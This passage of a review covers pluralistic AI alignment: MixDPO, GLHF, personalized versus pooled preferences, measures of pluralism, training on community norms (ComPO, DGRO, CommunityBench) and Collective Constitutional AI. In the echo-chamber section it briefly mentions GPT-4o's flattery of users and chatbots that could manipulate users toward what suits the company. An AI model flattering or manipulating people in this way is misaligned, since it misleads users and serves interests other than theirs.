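Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, leave the number of rewards at one and change the assumption that all raters are equally decisive. Recall that the DPO loss depends on $\lambda\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The weight $\lambda$ therefore also determines how decisive DPO takes raters to be. MixDPO draws it from a distribution $p$, which it learns during training, and averages:

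$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim p}\big[\sigma(\lambda\Delta)\big]$$

For example, suppose $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and a rater makes a choice that strongly contradicts the model, with $\Delta=-40$. DPO with $\lambda=0.1$ would pull the model hard towards that choice. MixDPO would pull about a seventh as hard, because the choice could easily have come from a rater with a weak preference.

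The team tested two shapes for the distribution, log-normal and gamma. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each tuned model's answers to those of the same model before preference tuning.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama, 1 billion | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
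| Community Alignment | Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic's dataset | Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic's dataset | Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO everywhere, though its gain was statistically significant only for Pythia on PRISM. The gamma version had the largest gain and the largest losses. On Community Alignment, all three methods made Pythia worse than before preference tuning.

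Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO widened the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers for every demographic subgroup in PRISM. This doesn't quite show that MixDPO served the subgroups better, since the gap can widen without the model ranking more pairs correctly.

The bigger limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that MixDPO models how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is. Because the weight $\lambda$ is always positive, it can't represent a rater who wants the opposite of what the majority wants. At best, the loss treats firm dissent as near-indifference. MixDPO is probably more useful for noisy data than for divided opinion.

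### A guarantee for every named group

The methods so far either produce a single model or try to discover the groups. Companies often know something about their users from account settings and saved memories, and could use that information to give different people different answers. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published a method for this, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF).

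A developer names the groups in advance, and the problem is hard because the groups may overlap. Suppose older users prefer one answer and users with children prefer another. An older user with children belongs to both groups but can receive only one answer at a time. Training a separate model for each combination of $K$ groups could require up to $2^K$ models, most of them with very little data.

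GLHF instead keeps one distribution of answers and one weight for each group. A user receives a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. When a user compares two answers, the method updates the distribution and weight of every group that user belongs to, and the final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds of training. The objective is that, within each group $k$, no fixed distribution $q$ should beat the policy $\pi$ by more than a small error:

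$$\max_q\;P_k\big(q\text{ beats }\pi\big)\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon_k}{2}$$

This applies NLHF's goal for the whole population to every group at once, and $q$ must stay within the same KL limit as the policy. The error $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons from group $k$. Reaching the same error for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up half of them therefore takes 50 times as many comparisons in total.

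If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, each group gets the same bound on its distortion (the worst-case loss of average welfare) that NLHF gives the whole population. The bound improves if a group's members want similar things. When nearly all of them share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best possible value.

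Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of the same four coffees from a public tasting. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training, and used the ratings of people held out from training to measure welfare. The six groups were everybody, plus groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each group's benchmark was the fixed mixture of coffees that would suit it best.

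With GLHF, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, meaning that the best fixed mixture for that group would have given it 8% more welfare. With NLHF the figure was 1.28. Serving the four coffees equally often, without learning anything, gave 1.12. So most of GLHF's advantage over NLHF comes from not leaving groups worse off than equal serving would. NLHF raised average welfare by serving the most popular coffees more often, which did leave several groups worse off in this way.

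The theory guarantees nothing when raters never make mistakes, as the simulated raters in this test didn't, so it's encouraging that GLHF worked. With noisier raters ($\beta=4$), the figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages, backgrounds and tastes and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for picking answers at random.

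Nobody has yet used GLHF to train a language model, which can give far more than four or six possible answers. The team also chose the coffee groups partly from a sample of the ratings, which may have favoured groups with distinctive tastes. The method helps only if the named groups predict what people want, and it guarantees nothing for a group that nobody named.

### Personal instead of pooled preferences

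If serving groups is better than serving everyone alike, we might go further and serve each person separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for this, on the grounds that pooled training optimizes for an "average user" who may not exist. When people ask about a technical idea, some want formal notation and others want an analogy. Both are right about what helps them, and a blend of the two may help neither. Personalization could improve the experience for people with unusual preferences without making it worse for anyone else.

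A developer can personalize a model by putting a user's stated preferences and past conversations in the prompt, or by training a small set of extra parameters for each user. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. These gains are good evidence that a model can match a person's style, but they don't show that it can learn the person's position on contested values, or that it should act on that position.

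#### Echo chambers

A model that learns a person's opinions may keep confirming them. Gârbacea thinks this could be worse than with news feeds, because a chatbot also interprets and summarizes information for its user. The chatbot could also exploit what it knows about a person to persuade them, or gradually shift their wishes towards whatever suits the company. GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI partly blamed on user feedback, suggests that the risk is real.

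Gârbacea replies that pooled models have the opposite fault, citing a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The proposed solution is to satisfy a user's preferences while requiring that they still see other views. Many people would probably endorse this requirement if asked, but it gives them something other than what they choose, so the developer needs a justification beyond those choices.

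#### Privacy

A detailed record of someone's preferences is sensitive because a model can infer political views, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless choices. Gârbacea recommends collecting as little as possible and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. GLHF has a milder version of the same problem, since it requires data on which groups each user belongs to.

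#### Thin data

Most people will make few comparisons. If a user picks their favourite of two styles 80% of the time, five choices identify it with 94% probability. If they pick it only 60% of the time, the probability is 68%. Style comes up in every conversation, but end-of-life care may come up once, so a system has much less evidence about the preferences that matter most. It then has to infer those preferences from similar users, which brings back the problem of deciding who is similar.

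*Who Should We Listen to More?*, a paper from October 2026, proposes spending a limited human feedback budget on questions to people whose preferences the model captures poorly, or whom the developer gives priority, and using an AI model's labels for the remaining comparisons. Using the human choices to correct bias in the AI labels improved results for the worst-served people.

#### Decisions that must be the same for everyone

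Some behaviour should not vary with the user. Gârbacea would let systems personalize tone, length and level of detail freely, but answers on value-laden topics only with safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties must be the same for everybody. A user who prefers to hear that vaccines don't work should get the same facts as anyone else.

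This seems right, but it limits how much personalization can solve. Personalization can take questions of taste out of the pooled reward, but the most contested questions still need a collective answer. People disagree about where the boundaries are, for instance about whether an offensive joke harms anyone besides the person who asked for it. A company has to set one boundary for all its users, and to set it fairly, it must combine their views. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a right to contest the result.

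### How can we tell whether a method worked?

A personalized model might suit each of its users without showing how opinion is divided. Researchers disagree about whether personalization is a kind of pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as steerable pluralism towards one person, whereas Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two. Wu and Bodhwani mainly recommend that anyone who claims success should state which target they mean and whose judgments define it.

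Two proposed measures of Overton pluralism are coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the positions people support that the model includes in its answer. Validity is the share of the positions in the answer that people support. If people support three positions on car-free streets, and a model lists four positions that include only two of those three, its coverage is 67% and its validity is 50%. Without the validity measure, a model could improve its result by inventing positions.

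A change in a model's answers isn't enough to show steerable pluralism, because the model may overshoot. Suppose 60% of older residents support car-free streets. A model answers yes 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as an older resident. The instruction moved the answers in the right direction but increased the error from 10 points to 35. A good test also includes questions on which groups hardly differ, to check whether the model produces a false difference.

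For distributional pluralism, a common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is easy to satisfy on average while getting every group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question:

| | People who say yes | Model's prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
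| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model has reversed the two groups' views, but the errors cancel in the overall split because $\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.2)$ equals $\tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.8)$. A developer who checked only that split would find no error.

The distance can also be small even when the model leaves out an opinion entirely. If people split 70/20/10 between three answers and the model predicts 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. The human figures are also uncertain. With 50 respondents in a subgroup, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so dividing people into smaller groups soon produces differences that are only noise.

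A model may give correct answers while applying the wrong values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models reached decisions with how particular organizations wanted them reached. In one area, models that differed greatly in how closely they matched were about equally accurate, so checking only their decisions wouldn't have shown which organization's values they were applying.

Researchers should also compare new methods with simply prompting the model for what they want. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, tested Modular Pluralism, which combines a main model with several smaller ones trained on particular communities' texts. For every model tested, ordinary prompting covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism did, though newer models may give different results.

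### What researchers have left untested

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 specified both a target and a real group of people to measure it against. Some of those covered more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

| Target | Whole population | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

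The counts depend on the survey's strict criteria, and a count of zero doesn't prove that nobody has studied the problem. The zero for steering towards a whole population may be mostly due to classification, since instructions to follow a perspective often don't name a population.

The two zeros in the Overton row are more serious. A model that lists "all reasonable views" relies on somebody's idea of what is reasonable, and none of the 29 works checked that idea separately with different countries or subgroups. A position that most of the population finds extreme may be ordinary within a religious minority, and the model would omit it without anyone noticing. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording both the positions each group offers and the positions it considers defensible. A model could then report which views have support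 in every group and which have support mainly in one.

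## How can a community's own norms be built into a model?

*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses two popular history forums on Reddit to show how much the standard for a good answer depends on where someone posts it. People ask similar questions in both, but r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources, and r/History has no such rule. A two-sentence reply about the fall of Rome, written from memory, might be welcome in r/History but unacceptable in r/AskHistorians.

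A norm is a standard that a group expects its members to follow, which makes it different from the sum of their private tastes. A regular on r/AskHistorians may enjoy a joke about Nero and still want the moderators to delete it. A norm isn't a demographic average either. Two forums can have members of the same ages and nationalities but opposite rules, and one person can follow both sets of rules in the same evening. (The Community Alignment dataset, despite its name, samples countries.)

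Many norms are unwritten. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the subreddits they studied had no description of their norms. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) calls the detailed, culturally embedded standards of a particular community "thick" morality, and contrasts them with "thin" principles meant to apply everywhere. "Be respectful" is a thin principle, and a chatbot can't work out from it whether people in a grief forum want advice or only sympathy.

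### Telling the model where a comparison came from

The simplest method is to record which community made each choice and give the reward model that information. Suppose 80% of voters in r/History prefer a short reply to a long one, and 80% in r/AskHistorians prefer the long one. If each forum supplies half of the data, the pooled choices split evenly and the reward model learns no difference between the replies. With the forum's name as an input, it can learn to score the short reply about 1.4 points higher than the long one in r/History and about 1.4 points lower in r/AskHistorians.

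Kumar and colleagues built a community's norms into a model by putting the subreddit's name before the prompt in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO. The DPO loss is otherwise unchanged.

The comparisons came from Reddit votes. Early comments collect more upvotes because more people see them, so the team kept a pair only if the winning comment appeared later than the losing one and still got at least twice as many upvotes. This gave about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality.

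The team trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and recruited people to judge its replies for eight subreddits. Three people judged each pair of replies, guessing which would get more upvotes in that subreddit. They chose the model trained with subreddit names 46.5% of the time and ordinary DPO 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%, while the results for history were mixed. About 42% of the judges were new to the subreddit they judged and prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes.

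Ordinary DPO had no information about which subreddit a reply was for, so the model that did would be expected to have some advantage. A better test gives that same model the wrong subreddit's name. With GPT-4 as the judge, replies written under a random subreddit's name beat those under the right name only 41 to 48% of the time, depending on the subject. So the model had learned something specific to each community, but the effect was modest.

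### Is a community's name enough?

A developer could skip the training and tell a capable model which community it is writing for. This is a form of steerable pluralism, but the model may rely on stereotypes where it has no data about that community.

*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 207 subreddits. The models wrote comments on news articles about COVID-19, and the researchers compared the attitude and tone of these comments with those of real ones from 2020. Naming the subreddit made the models better at reproducing each community's general character, such as how negative it was on average, but it hardly helped them predict reactions to a particular article. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time without the name and 62% with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure rose from 59% to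 63%.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding the subreddit's name also improved the match in tone for 79 subreddits and worsened it for 85. When the prompt also included the subreddit's description of itself and a request for step-by-step reasoning, the models produced almost exactly the right amount of sarcasm overall, but matched the tone of individual reactions less well. Some of the changes for individual subreddits are probably chance, because the test had only about ten posts from each and the models wrote one comment per post. Still, the pattern is what we'd expect if the models applied a community's reputation to every post.

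### A benchmark for community preferences

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, gave models more to go on than a name. Their benchmark has 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each item comes with a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the community's popular posts and comments, describing its values and style of conversation. The benchmark has four tasks, and this table shows the best and worst results among 17 models:

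| Task | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the reply the community prefers | Accuracy | 40.3% (DeepSeek-V3) | 29.6% (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) |
| Predict how approval divides between replies | Rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation | 0.17 (Grok-4) | 0.01 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Work out which community produced a pattern of votes | Accuracy | 84.3% (GPT-4o) | 29.2% (DeepSeek-R1) |
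| Write a reply in the community's style | Rating from head-to-head comparisons | 812 (DeepSeek-R1) | −509 (InternLM3, 8 billion) |

There were four replies to choose from on average, so guessing would find the preferred one about 25% of the time. Even the best model's accuracy was far closer to 25% than to 100%, and Lin and Wei conclude that models have a limited ability to capture what particular communities prefer. Accuracy was also lower for communities with fewer subscribers.

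The high scores for recognizing communities are weak evidence that a model has learned their norms. When Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy. It could apparently identify a baking forum, for example, from the subject and vocabulary of a discussion, without using what bakers approve of.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the low scores. Reddit publishes only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 votes against 5 or 100 against 95, and Lin and Wei had to estimate the missing counts. In describing the benchmark, they don't mention correcting for early comments getting more votes, or testing how well a community's own members would do. If members could pick the winning reply only half the time, 40% would be a good result. DeepSeek-R1's top choice on the second task was right only 9.6% of the time, which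 is worse than guessing, but the cause may be technical. Lin and Wei capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and a model that reasons at length may reach the cap before it answers. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the scores don't describe models from late 2026.

Models did better with a written profile than with basic information about the subreddit, and better still with the raw conversations. This finding is useful for any method, because real examples of what people write evidently contain cues that a summary leaves out.

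### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities can't supply comparisons. They may be too small to pay raters, and outsiders may not understand them. Asking members of an eating disorder support forum to judge upsetting replies could harm them. Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* using replies the community has already accepted, meaning those that stayed up and that people upvoted, answered or shared. Replies that suit a community tend to resemble one another, so a new reply that resembles many accepted ones probably suits it too.

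The method, DGRO for short, works as follows:

1. Convert every accepted reply, and the conversation it answered, into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
2. For a new conversation, find the 150 most similar past conversations and collect the accepted replies to them.
3. Give each candidate reply $x$ a density, which is high when many of those accepted replies $x_j$ are close to it:

$$\text{density}(x)=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

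4. Treat the candidate with the higher density as the winner and the other as the loser.
5. Run ordinary DPO on these artificial pairs.

The width $\sigma$ depends on the typical distance between replies. An accepted reply at a distance of $0.5\sigma$ adds 0.88 to the sum, one at $2\sigma$ adds 0.14, and one at $3\sigma$ adds 0.01. If there were three accepted replies, a candidate $0.5\sigma$, $1\sigma$ and $2\sigma$ away from them would have a density of 0.54, and one $2\sigma$, $2\sigma$ and $3\sigma$ away would have a density of 0.09. DGRO would treat the first candidate as the community's choice.

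Gerard and Volkova checked this against Reddit votes that the method hadn't used. The table shows how often voters preferred the reply with the higher density. The "whole forum" column uses a random sample of replies from any conversation, and the last column shows results for a reward model trained on labelled comparisons.

| Subreddit | Density, whole forum | Density, similar conversations | Trained reward model |
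|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHR | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/AskHistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/AskBaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |

These are good results for a method without labels, and they show that norms depend on the kind of conversation as well as the forum. Density also did better where voters agreed more strongly. But in this test, the pool of past replies included those that had lost their comparisons. Density therefore measured how typical a reply was of the forum, and the test shows that typical replies tend to be popular. Gerard and Volkova also didn't compare density with a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply.

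They then used DGRO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model for eating disorder communities on three platforms and for Russian-language discussions of armed conflict. Three language models judged which replies were more relevant and authentic. These judges preferred DGRO's replies to the untuned model's 72 to 81% of the time, but preferred them to replies from a model simply fine-tuned on the community's posts only 54 to 58% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the community's text, and a little from density. The judges agreed with the majority of three human experts in 78% of cases.

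DGRO can fail badly when no candidate response is close to anything the community has accepted. In one conversation, someone argued that semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, was not necessarily unsafe from a compounding pharmacy. A community member with medical training replied that nobody could guarantee the safety of such products. Neither of the model's two candidates was good, but the density ranking still placed a definition of the keto diet above the other.

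### Acceptance is not endorsement

A post can stay up because members like it, because moderators missed it, or because objecting seemed pointless. Gerard and Volkova themselves say that acceptance describes how norms operate in practice, and they warn against reading it as endorsement or consent. Acceptance also reflects only the people who take part. Members who read without posting don't appear in the data, and neither do those who left because they disliked how the forum treated them. Anyone who can organize enough votes or replies can change what the model learns.

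Dissenters who stay are at a disadvantage too. Suppose 70% of a support forum's accepted replies offer sympathy and 30% offer blunt advice, and the two kinds form equally tight clusters. A typical sympathetic reply has more than twice the density of a typical blunt one, so DGRO will mark the sympathetic reply as the winner every time, although the forum accepts both. ComPO has a similar problem because it adds up all of a subreddit's votes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes everyone in a community has the same preferences, and that the resulting models could reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree.

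DGRO does not distinguish harmful norms from helpful ones. If members of a forum praise one another for dangerous weight loss, DGRO will train a model that praises it too. Gerard and Volkova say that any correction has to come from outside the method, for instance by filtering the data or adding safety constraints afterwards.

Using these posts also raises a question of consent, because people wrote them for one another, often about their health, and did not agree to train a model by posting publicly. Gerard and Volkova argue that using existing posts avoids the ethical problems of asking vulnerable people to label data. This is true, but it also means that nobody has to ask them anything. The researchers recommend consulting the people affected before such a model is deployed in sensitive communities, and letting them opt out where feasible. Opting out later may achieve little. Kumar and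 colleagues point out that there may be no way to make a trained model unlearn a comment that its author has since deleted.

### Who belongs to the community?

All of this assumes that we know who belongs to a community. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) grouped about 300,000 Reddit users in five ways: by their main subreddit, by the subreddits they shared, by what they wrote about, by a mixture of those last two, and by who replied to whom. The other four groupings only partly matched the one based on main subreddit, scoring between 0.32 and 0.59 on a scale where 0 means unrelated groups and 1 means identical ones.

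The choice of grouping affected the trained models. A classifier that tried to identify which of ten communities a model's reply was meant for scored 0.26 when the communities were subreddits and 0.13 when they were clusters of people who wrote about similar things, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. None of the five groupings is the correct one. But a subreddit at least has members who chose to join and moderators they can complain to, whereas a cluster found by an algorithm has nobody who could object to how a model represents it.

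### Deciding from past cases

Communities also express their norms when they settle particular disputes. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents a method based on this idea, modelled on courts that follow precedent. Suppose a moderator has to decide whether to remove a comment inviting people to a chat server for a video game. The method retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as different in a way that matters. An invitation from a stranger advertising a server might count as a precedent, while one that a member had asked for might not. The decision follows the outcomes of the precedents.

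Chen and Zhang compared giving decision-makers precedents with giving them written rules. They used moderation decisions from three subreddits and toxicity ratings from two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse. Precedents improved accuracy in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and by 21 to 33 points when a language model did. The gain was not statistically significant for r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's behaviour and moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases.

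In those four groups, precedents helped only if they were binding. When people looked at past cases and then decided freely, they did no better than with written rules. One explanation is that their own sense of what was acceptable differed from the community's, and seeing examples wasn't enough to change it. However, accuracy here meant matching existing decisions or ratings, which favours a method that copies similar ones. If moderators have treated some members unfairly for years, precedents will reproduce that unfairness.

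A precedent contains the facts of a situation, which a ranking of two answers usually lacks. Anyone can also check which precedents led to a decision. Caputo describes a related project, funded by OpenAI, to build a collection of cases for guiding chatbots. Experts list the features that matter in a few starting cases, a language model varies those features to create new cases, and members of the public judge how an AI system responds to them. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, thinks the main benefit is aligning AI through detailed examples.

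### Communities that run their own bot or data

In the methods so far, researchers decide what a community's behaviour means. Kuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *Botender*, which instead lets members write their bot's instructions. They tested it for five days on six servers on the chat platform Discord.

Any participant could propose a task for the bot, such as responding to inappropriate language. The system then generated test cases likely to expose problems with the instruction, such as disagreement over what "inappropriate" means. Participants voted each of the bot's replies good or bad, edited the instruction, and could deploy it once it had three votes in favour. The six groups made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. One group of friends had the bot respond to angry messages like an old-time cowboy calming a horse, a norm for handling conflict that no general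 dataset would contain.

Participants gave the bot an average of 6.1 out of 7 for how well it reflected their community, though they had designed it themselves and received $100 for taking part. Representation was still a problem. In the largest server, six of the 429 members took part, so three people could change the bot for everyone. Server administrators also decide who gets access. Members controlled only the bot's instructions, not the values that the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had learned in training.

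Other projects give communities control over training data. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, worked with three organizations representing people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Image generators often depict these groups badly, and people have used AI to create fake influencers with Down syndrome to sell sexual content. Each organization selected and described 400 photographs showing its members as they want to be seen. It then adapted Creative Commons terms into its own licence, adding conditions such as restrictions on particular industries or a requirement to portray people respectfully.

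A project leader at each organization made the final decisions on its members' behalf. Two of the three leaders had the disability in question, and all worked for organizations that already had ways of consulting members, which is a stronger basis for speaking for a group than a count of upvotes. But the project asked the organizations to publish their datasets openly. A licence helps only if someone can enforce it, and the organizations remained worried about how they would detect or stop misuse.

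A dataset can be open without being under a community's control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings contributed by volunteers, with large datasets scraped from the web, which may be just as open but have no community governing them. Control over training is even rarer. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) finds that artists' cooperatives and trusts have worked out how to govern the storage and circulation of their data, but not yet how to govern what a model learns from it.

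### Local norms within shared limits

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes dividing authority over a model's behavior between several levels, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance. Individuals could adjust their own assistant, and communities and app developers could make larger changes, all within limits set at a higher level. In an eating disorder forum, members might decide whether the bot shares coping strategies or only listens, but a rule they can't change would forbid it from encouraging anyone to starve.

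This structure seems right, but it matters a great deal where the limits are set. Limits that are too loose don't protect vulnerable members or outsiders, and overly strict ones impose the majority's manners on everyone else, for instance by banning the dark humour that some patients use with one another. A reasonable test is whether a norm seriously harms somebody, rather than merely offending outsiders. Communities also need a way to contest a limit, since whoever sets it may know little about them.

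Gerard and Volkova consider their method unsuitable for a whole platform and best suited to large, stable communities whose values are compatible with the model's purpose. Small, polarized or fast-changing communities still need people to supervise the training explicitly, but small communities are among the least able to pay for this.

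## Can principles chosen by the public replace comparisons between answers?

Somebody has to set the shared limits within which communities can follow their own norms. A developer could let the public choose these limits and write them in a constitution, a list of principles for training the model. People can easily read and dispute a written rule against encouraging anyone to starve, but would find it almost impossible to spot that rule in 100,000 comparisons between answers.

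### How a principle becomes training data

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses the principles in two steps. In the first, the model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second step, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits one of the principles, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". Developers train a reward model on those choices and then continue as in ordinary RLHF.

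So training still relies on comparisons, but a model makes many of them. It also still applies a voting rule. In the café example, the principle about friendliness favours the encouraging answer, while a principle about being as objective as possible favours the blunt one. The reward model has no information about which principle the judge applied, so the principle is hidden context. If $w_k$ is the chance of drawing principle $k$, and $q_k(a,b)$ is the chance that the judge picks $a$ over $b$ under that principle, the reward model learns only from the average

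$$p(a,b)=\sum_k w_k\,q_k(a,b)$$

If the judge picks the encouraging answer three times out of four, that answer scores about 1.1 points higher, just as it would if three quarters of raters had preferred it. This amounts to a Borda count with principles in place of voters, so an idea that appears in two principles counts twice. The word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution Anthropic published in 2023. Whoever drafts the list therefore decides how much each idea counts, even if everyone agrees with every item.

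### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public write the list. They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, and most had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, and the participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, 275 statements remained.

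An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The team then scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Multiplying the groups' rates of support stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and a second group contains the rest. A statement supported by 95% of the first group and 40% of the second has 84% support overall but a score of only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40).

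The team took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff score was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agree with it. They merged similar statements so that no idea would count twice, and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

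About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human comparisons for helpfulness. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, such as age, religion and disability. The two models scored almost the same in general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%), and raters found them about equally helpful. The only other significant difference was 22 points on a chess-style rating for harmlessness, in favour of Anthropic's constitution. A gap of that size means winning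 about 53% of comparisons. (The results table labels the same figures "harmfulness", which would reverse the advantage.)

These results show that a developer can train a competitive model on principles from the public, but not that public participation caused the lower bias. The public constitution was more positively worded and less repetitive, so a company might get the same benefit by editing its own document in that style. The team also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

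Public input also didn't make the model more representative of public opinion. On US opinion polls, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model had learned to be impartial and so declined to answer more often. This seems reasonable, since people may well want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics. The public model was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

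The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from it, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### Consensus favours vague wording

A statement that takes a side on a contested question rarely gets 85% support from both groups, so this method tends to select statements that nobody minds. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists some of the shared "values" the exercise produced, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can both vote for the first, but that statement doesn't help a model answer a question about abortion.

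Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the split between agreement and disagreement was about as lopsided as 87 to 13. The researchers see this as evidence of common ground across partisan divides, and some of it probably is. But they acknowledge that people may support the same principle and disagree about how to apply it. Participants never saw how a model would behave under a principle. They also didn't say which principle should take priority when two conflict, and the researchers left those trade-offs to the model.

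### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a more specific alternative, the "moral graph". They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, may look for one that is open and one that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value. Under this definition, honesty is several values, because one person attends to how strong the evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words match what they feel.

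The team tested the method on 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and GPT-4 interviewed them about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about their own choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. Almost all participants (97%) produced a "values card", a short list of those considerations.

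Participants then compared the cards. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against further concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people moving from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

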